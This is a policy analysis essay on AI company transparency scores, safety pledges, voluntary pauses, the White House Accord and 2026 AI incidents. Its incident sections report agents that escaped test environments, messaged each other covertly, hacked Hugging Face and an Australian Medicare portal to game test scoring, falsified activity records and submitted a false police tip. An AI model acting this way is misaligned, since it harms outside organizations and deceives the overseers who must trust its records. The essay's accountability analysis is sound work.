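Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much AI developers disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use the models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to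 Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points.

Changes in method account for some of this movement. Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies submitting information that they had not published before. For 2025 the team added several companies and changed the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms that the changes made some indicators harder to meet. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

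Five large members of the Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, publishing scores puts pressure mainly on the companies at the bottom.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their disclosures. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Each company's overall score is the average of its grades in those areas, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

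| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four of the eight companies with an earlier grade did worse, and only Meta improved. But small differences can change a grade, and OpenAI missed keeping its C+ by 0.02 points. The leaders have improved over a longer period. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic received a C and no other company scored above D+, according to a press report quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

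These grades are expert opinions about largely self-reported evidence. The institute can't verify what the companies report, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

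One of the experts' main criticisms is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anyone can compare the documents this criticism is based on.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause. As late as May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

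Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time a longer laboratory study produced results, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

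Anthropic also blames politics and the limits of what one company can do. It had hoped that governments would join in as the dangers became clearer, but federal policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it expected to need were beyond any single company. The research organization RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic argues in the policy that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

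The new policy keeps the safeguards Anthropic already had, known as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. These include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and protection against theft. Stronger security, designed to stop state-backed thieves, is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with high requirements and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with lower requirements and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

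In return, Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding. Outside experts will review the risk reports in certain circumstances. Williams and Freund welcome the reports, particularly because they can cover models Anthropic uses only internally, but they object that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

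People can dispute how much the old promise bound Anthropic. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself, although it had always been able to revise the policy.

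Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have kept its promise to pause. They think it is better to drop such a promise openly than to keep it and find a way around it. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. But they note that an actual pause would have been a credible warning, and that other companies may copy the weaker promise without copying the reports. They argue that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds its competitors too.

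The case for honesty is persuasive, but it doesn't make the promise any stronger. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain by itself but withdrew the promise that might have forced it to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 2026.

An unenforceable promise can still change what a company does. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters because its safety policy required them, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's policy, and legislators later drew on these documents in writing binding rules. This is Anthropic's own account, but the filters and the competitors' frameworks do exist.

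### OpenAI's clause on competitors

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has had a different kind of exception, which allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous and would limit what its own precautions could achieve. To use the exception, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

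These conditions make the clause narrower than a general right to copy competitors. But OpenAI itself decides whether they are met, and a company that is slightly safer than a careless rival may still be unsafe. If several companies adopt the same rule, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute criticized OpenAI's clause on these grounds, and Stelling and colleagues share this concern about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

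A promise that depends on what other companies do can still support cooperation, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. Current frameworks give them limited information about this.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, they attached heavy conditions: several well-resourced companies in different countries, including China, would have to stop simultaneously and verifiably. Neither company offered to go first, but by the end of August each had stopped some of its work on its own.

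After its agents breached Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

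In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Soon afterwards, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

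The losses are easier to measure in time than in money. OpenAI seems to have lost fairly little from its August pause, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run. Anthropic lost several weeks of some training and the information that the external tests might have provided. The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra probably led to larger losses, because the pause had no announced end date and the shelving meant giving up a planned product launch.

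Anthropic had already removed the promise to pause from its policy when it paused, so its pause does not show that safety promises work. OpenAI paused training after its models had acted outside their permitted limits, but a safety framework is supposed to stop work earlier, when a test reveals a dangerous capability and before anyone outside the company is affected.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits that description better, because the company acted on its own test results. It is the strongest evidence here for voluntary restraint. But OpenAI made the decision while Congress was considering new safety laws and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating several AI companies. It might have treated the same results differently if neither had been happening.

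The pauses also suggest that a company will sometimes give up time to a rival. They are consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that firms hold back when the danger to themselves is high enough, and an incident can make that danger much harder to ignore. Such restraint may weaken as memory of the incident fades. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to the company that loses money by waiting.

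AI companies that slow down together risk antitrust suits. Plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document sets out four layers of control. On 3 December the companies met officials from the government's AI task force and agreed on dates for putting these controls in place, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

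| Layer | Its task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them out of systems they have no permission to enter | Process announced by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any faults | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
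| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the team and the auditor | First compliance review by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

The Accord avoids some of the weaknesses of the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that governments ask for precise promises, target the right companies, and let the public verify the results. The Accord now has dates, and it applies to a small group of companies, most of which develop frontier models. It should be possible to check whether a company has hired an auditor.

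The public will find it much harder to learn what the auditor discovers. Under the Accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the published terms don't require the company to release them. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, at least until the signatories agree on common ones at the regular meetings they have promised to hold. A company could therefore meet every deadline with inadequate controls, and the public might not know.

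The Accord has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds no formal enforcement mechanism. The Accord's text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law. For now, the FTC, whose investigation covers deceptive practices, might act against a company that publicly and falsely claims to have an auditor. A company that openly decides not to hire one would break its promise, but the Accord gives nobody the power to make it comply.

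## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about disclosure and remedy?

Under the White House Accord, companies are supposed to keep their models out of systems they have no permission to enter. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already entered such systems before the companies signed it. In each case, the developer was testing or using the model internally and had not chosen the outside organization as a target. The victims usually could not tell whose model had entered their systems, so they depended on the developer to notice and tell them.

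### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents built on these models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

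OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking evaluation, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to stop. A second alert on 5 July revealed that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of that response did not realize how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

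Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on 19 July started the investigation that, on 20 July, connected OpenAI's agents to the attack. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

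### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. A website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the blocks and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics, internal file names and parts of the site's program files, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

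OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address the public uses to report security flaws. Documents tabled in parliament and summarized in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the email almost 36 hours after it was sent. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time.

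Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual figure for the delay between the breach and OpenAI's email. That figure apparently combines an American date for the breach with an Australian date for the email, since the gap is 83 days on either country's calendar. The portal stayed online for five days after the email, so anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it for 88 days after OpenAI's agent did. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 34 of those days.

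ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

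On 16 September, six days after that email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six examples that did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware points out that cases affecting a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". An early announcement could show attackers a flaw that the victim hasn't fixed, which is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the victim privately.

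### Anthropic's test models and Google's Gemini

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the tests back to April. CoinGape's *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Sent False Tip to Philadelphia Police* reports that a misconfigured environment left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

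Two later disclosures did not involve hacking. One of Anthropic's test models submitted a visa application through a public form on the US State Department's website in May and another 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. An official said nobody had processed the applications and no agency systems were compromised (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

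The other concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a police tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched a suspect's description. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator read it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable", Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

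Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, the Ukrainian news site bzh.life reported in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Google confirmed the breaches in September, after the press had reported them. It is unclear when Google discovered the breaches or when the three companies learned about them.

### How long the delays lasted

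The table shows when each developer discovered the incident and when the victim and the public found out. If only the month of an event is known, the count starts on the last day of that month, so it is a minimum. A dash means the date is unclear.

| Incident | Event | Developer discovered it | Victim told | Event to notice | Discovery to notice | Event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
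| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 9 days | 1 day or less | 5 days (by Hugging Face), 10 days (by OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days | 9 days | 83 days |
| Visa form, May | May | — | 8 October | At least 130 days | — | At least 131 days |
| Visa forms, August | August | — | 8 October | At least 38 days | — | At least 39 days |
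| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | — | — | — | — | At least 91 days for the earliest |
| Gemini's three breaches | May | — | — | — | — | At least 93 days |

In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the developer took longer to discover the incident than to report it. About 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and 72 of the 81 days in the Philadelphia case passed before Anthropic noticed the breach. The Hugging Face case was the exception because the company was monitoring its own systems. Australia's government was not monitoring its own well enough to detect the breach, and Albanese said that its investigation would also ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

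### Did any law require disclosure?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was in force throughout, and two of the developers are headquartered in San Francisco. But according to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny, the law counts an event as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model has deceived its developer.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this was because nobody was hurt and because California's AI law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer did not trigger the law either, according to The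 Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The same reasoning applies to the Medicare portal, the visa forms, the false tip and, from what is known, the Gemini breaches.

The clause on deception may cover the Hugging Face incident. Outside investigators found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity records. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. However, the agents were apparently trying to fool the program that scored the test, and the law also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow gave his answer 16 days before the investigators published these findings.

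Even if SB 53 had applied, it would have required OpenAI to report to California's emergency office, which receives reports confidentially. It would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or the Australian government. Under the statute's text, as published on CounselStack, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. An analysis prepared for the California Assembly instead described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. On that reading, a report about the Medicare breach would have been due in early July, weeks before OpenAI knew about it.

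The 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, and it probably would not have helped in these cases because the act's definitions are close to California's.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure as well as harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. But the act's exemption for research and testing probably covers the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model already in use, played a smaller part, so OpenAI may have had something to report if the damage was serious enough. The European Commission could not have enforced that duty in July because its powers only began on 2 August. For the breaches by Gemini and by Anthropic's models, the duty to report would also depend on how serious the damage was and whether the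 model was already on the market. A blocked false tip and unprocessed visa forms are unlikely to qualify as serious incidents anywhere.

Ordinary breach-notification law places the duty to disclose on the company that held the data. California, for example, requires a hacked company to disclose a theft of personal data. Legislators had no reason to expect intruders to report themselves, but when an AI agent causes the breach, its developer may have the only complete record of what happened. The Medicare portal also held no personal medical records, so the breach did not meet the usual condition for notification. A briefing for the responsible Australian minister stated that the breach had no regulatory implications.

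None of these laws clearly required OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to notify the organizations their models had reached. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, concludes that the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It is also hard to tell whether developers obey the law in the cases it covers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

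### An investigation by invitation

The most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face attack comes from two METR employees and a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

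The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how their test was scored. The investigators also questioned the most common explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Many had been given impossible tasks and already knew how to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Some agents carried on although they had recognized in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained small falsifications of the record. These findings could help prevent another attack, and OpenAI drew on them for its own report.

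OpenAI invited the investigators and set the terms. They worked on its premises for six days, though the initial plan was for two. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded OpenAI's response to the incident and its plans to prevent another. The company could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators could describe the terms of their access, and they say they disclosed any important redactions.

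METR accepted no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

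OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting scrutiny that no law required and for giving the investigators more data when they asked. But the terms prevented them from asking whether OpenAI responded properly to what it knew, the most important question for accountability. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

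METR had called for much deeper investigations shortly after the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also wants them to judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. In a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader proposed a legal requirement for such access after sufficiently serious incidents, modelled on US transport accident investigations.

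Australia's inquiry differs because the government owns the portal that the agent entered. Services Australia could compare its own logs with OpenAI's account, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, is helping with a forensic investigation. Neither agency needed OpenAI's permission to examine the portal, but both depended on the company for information about the agent, including why it had ignored the blocks.

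### Remedies and sanctions

OpenAI's remedies for the Hugging Face attack are mostly changes to its own systems. It stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, restricted internet access in its research environment, and promised to monitor its models' reasoning more closely. It also told the maker of the compromised software about the flaw its agents had used. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, accepted that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but that did not settle who should pay for the damage.

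In Australia, OpenAI apologized publicly and offered technical help. It also said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on AI-assisted reviews of old records to look for other incidents. Anthropic ended the automated test that produced the false tip and added another check for future tests. It is also changing its training to make models less likely to work around a restriction when they can't complete a task, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

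These measures may prevent further harm, but they don't compensate for harm already done, and each company decided for itself what was enough. Officials have so far investigated but not imposed penalties. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, Australia set up a task force that is considering whether anyone committed an offence, and the FTC was already investigating several developers. In October the White House's AI task force demanded that companies report and fix such incidents, but it didn't specify a penalty for those that don't.

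The incidents have had more effect on proposed laws. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. The proposed trigger, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, is conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare portal incident, but not the visa forms or the false tip, because the models in those cases used forms open to anyone.

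### What a binding duty might have changed

A law could have required each developer to notify the victim within a fixed time of discovering the incident, whether or not anyone was injured. For the three incidents with known dates, the next table shows how long after the event the victim would have been notified under such a law. It assumes that developers would have taken all the time allowed unless they actually gave notice sooner.

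| Incident | Actual delay | With a 15-day limit | With a 72-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 9 days | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 83 days | 69 days | 57 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 81 days | 81 days | 75 days |

The duty would have made the clearest difference in Australia, where the 72-hour limit would have brought the notice forward by at least 26 days, and by more if OpenAI discovered the breach before 12 August. Services Australia could then have closed the flaw almost four weeks earlier, if it had reacted at the same speed. Hugging Face would have gained no time, and the Philadelphia police would have gained at most six days.

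A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten the time before discovery. It might lengthen it, because a company that must report whatever it finds, and may be penalized for it, has a reason not to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search its old records. A duty to monitor would counter the incentive not to look, so OpenAI's proposal for California could be more valuable than a shorter deadline, provided someone outside the company checks the monitoring.

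An earlier report might have mattered most before the Hugging Face attack. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of part of its research systems. If the law had required companies to report such containment failures within 72 hours, an authority would have known by 8 July, three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face. With a 15-day limit, the report could have arrived a week after the attack ended. But OpenAI's own specialists had investigated the failure and decided it was safe to resume testing. A regulator would have needed enough expertise to disagree and the power to stop the tests, which SB 53 does not provide.

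The Australian documents give reason to doubt that officials would have acted in time. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline, and it first rated the incident's impact as low. The country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, when a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told it. A reporting law would specify who should receive such messages, but the recipients would still have to read them and know what to do. If developers had to report every containment failure, officials could also miss the serious ones among the trivial ones.

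Some of these failures began with mistakes that no reporting duty addresses. Anthropic left a test connected to the internet. In the Philadelphia case, its instructions prohibited creating accounts, making purchases and entering personal information but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms, according to CoinGape. A careful outside auditor might have caught the internet connection. People in well-run organizations also make omissions like the one in the instructions, and these become more harmful as models become more able to act.

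California considered stronger rules in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. It would have required the leading developers to undergo annual outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and Calvin argues that audits could have helped prevent this kind of incident. Wiener may be right, but it is more doubtful that audits would have prevented the attack, since an annual audit would have had to find weaknesses in a test environment that OpenAI's own security staff had inspected only days earlier.

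### The incidents nobody disclosed

All of these calculations depend on incidents that someone chose to reveal or that journalists uncovered. In July, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and cautioned that silence from Google, Meta and others did not mean they had none. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems about two months earlier. Meta disclosed an incident within days of the report. Mission Local reported that Reuters had linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May.

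The known cases are a small part of the total. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about security incidents involving its agents, and most of those organizations have not been publicly named. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* described 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. Many of these incidents may have been harmless to outsiders, so they can't simply be added to OpenAI's figure.

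This makes comparisons between developers unreliable. OpenAI has the longest public list of incidents, but it has spent heavily on searching its records and has let outsiders examine some of them. A developer that keeps few records, or never reviews them, could have a worse safety record but a better reputation. The delays in the tables are probably shorter than they would be if every incident were known, because the tables can't include incidents that remain secret and so have no notice date.

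## Can courts and insurers hold AI developers to account without AI-specific law?

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer even in a country with no AI statute. Ordinary law lets them sue over careless conduct, defective products, misleading sales claims, unauthorized access to computers and broken contracts. OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A court can make a company hand over documents, pay damages and sometimes stop the conduct at issue, so litigation serves some of the purposes of binding oversight. However, courts usually act only after the harm has happened and somebody has sued.

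| Legal route | What the claimant must show | Typical difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused damage | Deciding what a careful developer would have done |
| Product liability | A defect caused the damage, in some claims whether or not the maker was careless | A court may treat a chatbot as a service |
| Consumer protection | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly | Bystanders are not consumers of the product |
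| Computer-misuse law | The defendant knowingly entered a system without permission | An agent may enter it without the company's knowledge |
| Contract | The company broke its agreement with the claimant | Strangers have no agreement, and developers' terms often cap damages |

### What a claimant must prove

Negligence is the most general of these claims, and AI complicates all four of its elements. The claimant must show that the developer owed them a *duty* to take care, which is easier for a customer than for someone a customer attacks. Plaintiffs in several suits against OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI told a federal court that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The plaintiffs amended their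 claims, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

*Breach* means the developer took too little care. American courts often apply the Learned Hand formula, under which a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a $1 million filter would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, the expected loss is $5 million, so a company that leaves the filter out is negligent. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Htin) explains why breach is harder to judge with AI. Engineers can't check a neural network line by line, and a doctor can't verify a tumour detector that relies on patterns people cannot see. Courts may then infer carelessness from the accident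 itself, which gives developers little guidance in advance.

*Causation* is difficult to prove when a person's own decision comes between the AI system and the harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. The two estates sued OpenAI separately, and in April 2026 a federal judge allowed the son's case to continue alongside the mother's. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

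The final element is *damage*. Negligence law mainly compensates injury and harm to property, and often excludes purely financial losses. The Medicare breach apparently exposed no patient records, so few people could show any loss.

### Many contributors and hidden evidence

One company may train a model, another adapt it, and a third build it into a product that a customer then misuses. According to *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021), accountability requires that the parties broadly agree on who has to answer to whom and by what standard, and that the party that has to answer is able to do so. Here, each contributor can blame another, and perhaps none can explain what the system did.

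Lechterman also discusses the view that people can be accountable without being to blame, as an owner is for what a pet does. Strict liability works similarly, because the victim doesn't have to find an engineer who was to blame. Many legal systems also let a victim recover the full amount from one of several wrongdoers, who must then pursue the others for their shares. These rules help close the gap in responsibility, but the victim still has to connect at least one defendant to the harm.

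Without AI-specific law, blame can fall on the person with the least control. In Htin's example, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She had been watching a television show, but people are bad at supervising a machine that nearly always works. Htin would have courts presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognized safety standard.

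The developer usually also holds the evidence. The conservative commentator Robby Starbuck sued Google, alleging that its AI had falsely described him as a criminal and that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him, a number he got from Google's AI. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on an AI he called unreliable, but a Delaware judge let the defamation claim proceed in July 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). The judge had to assume at that stage that the alleged facts were true. Starbuck can now seek Google's records through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before a trial.

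### Garcia v. Character Technologies

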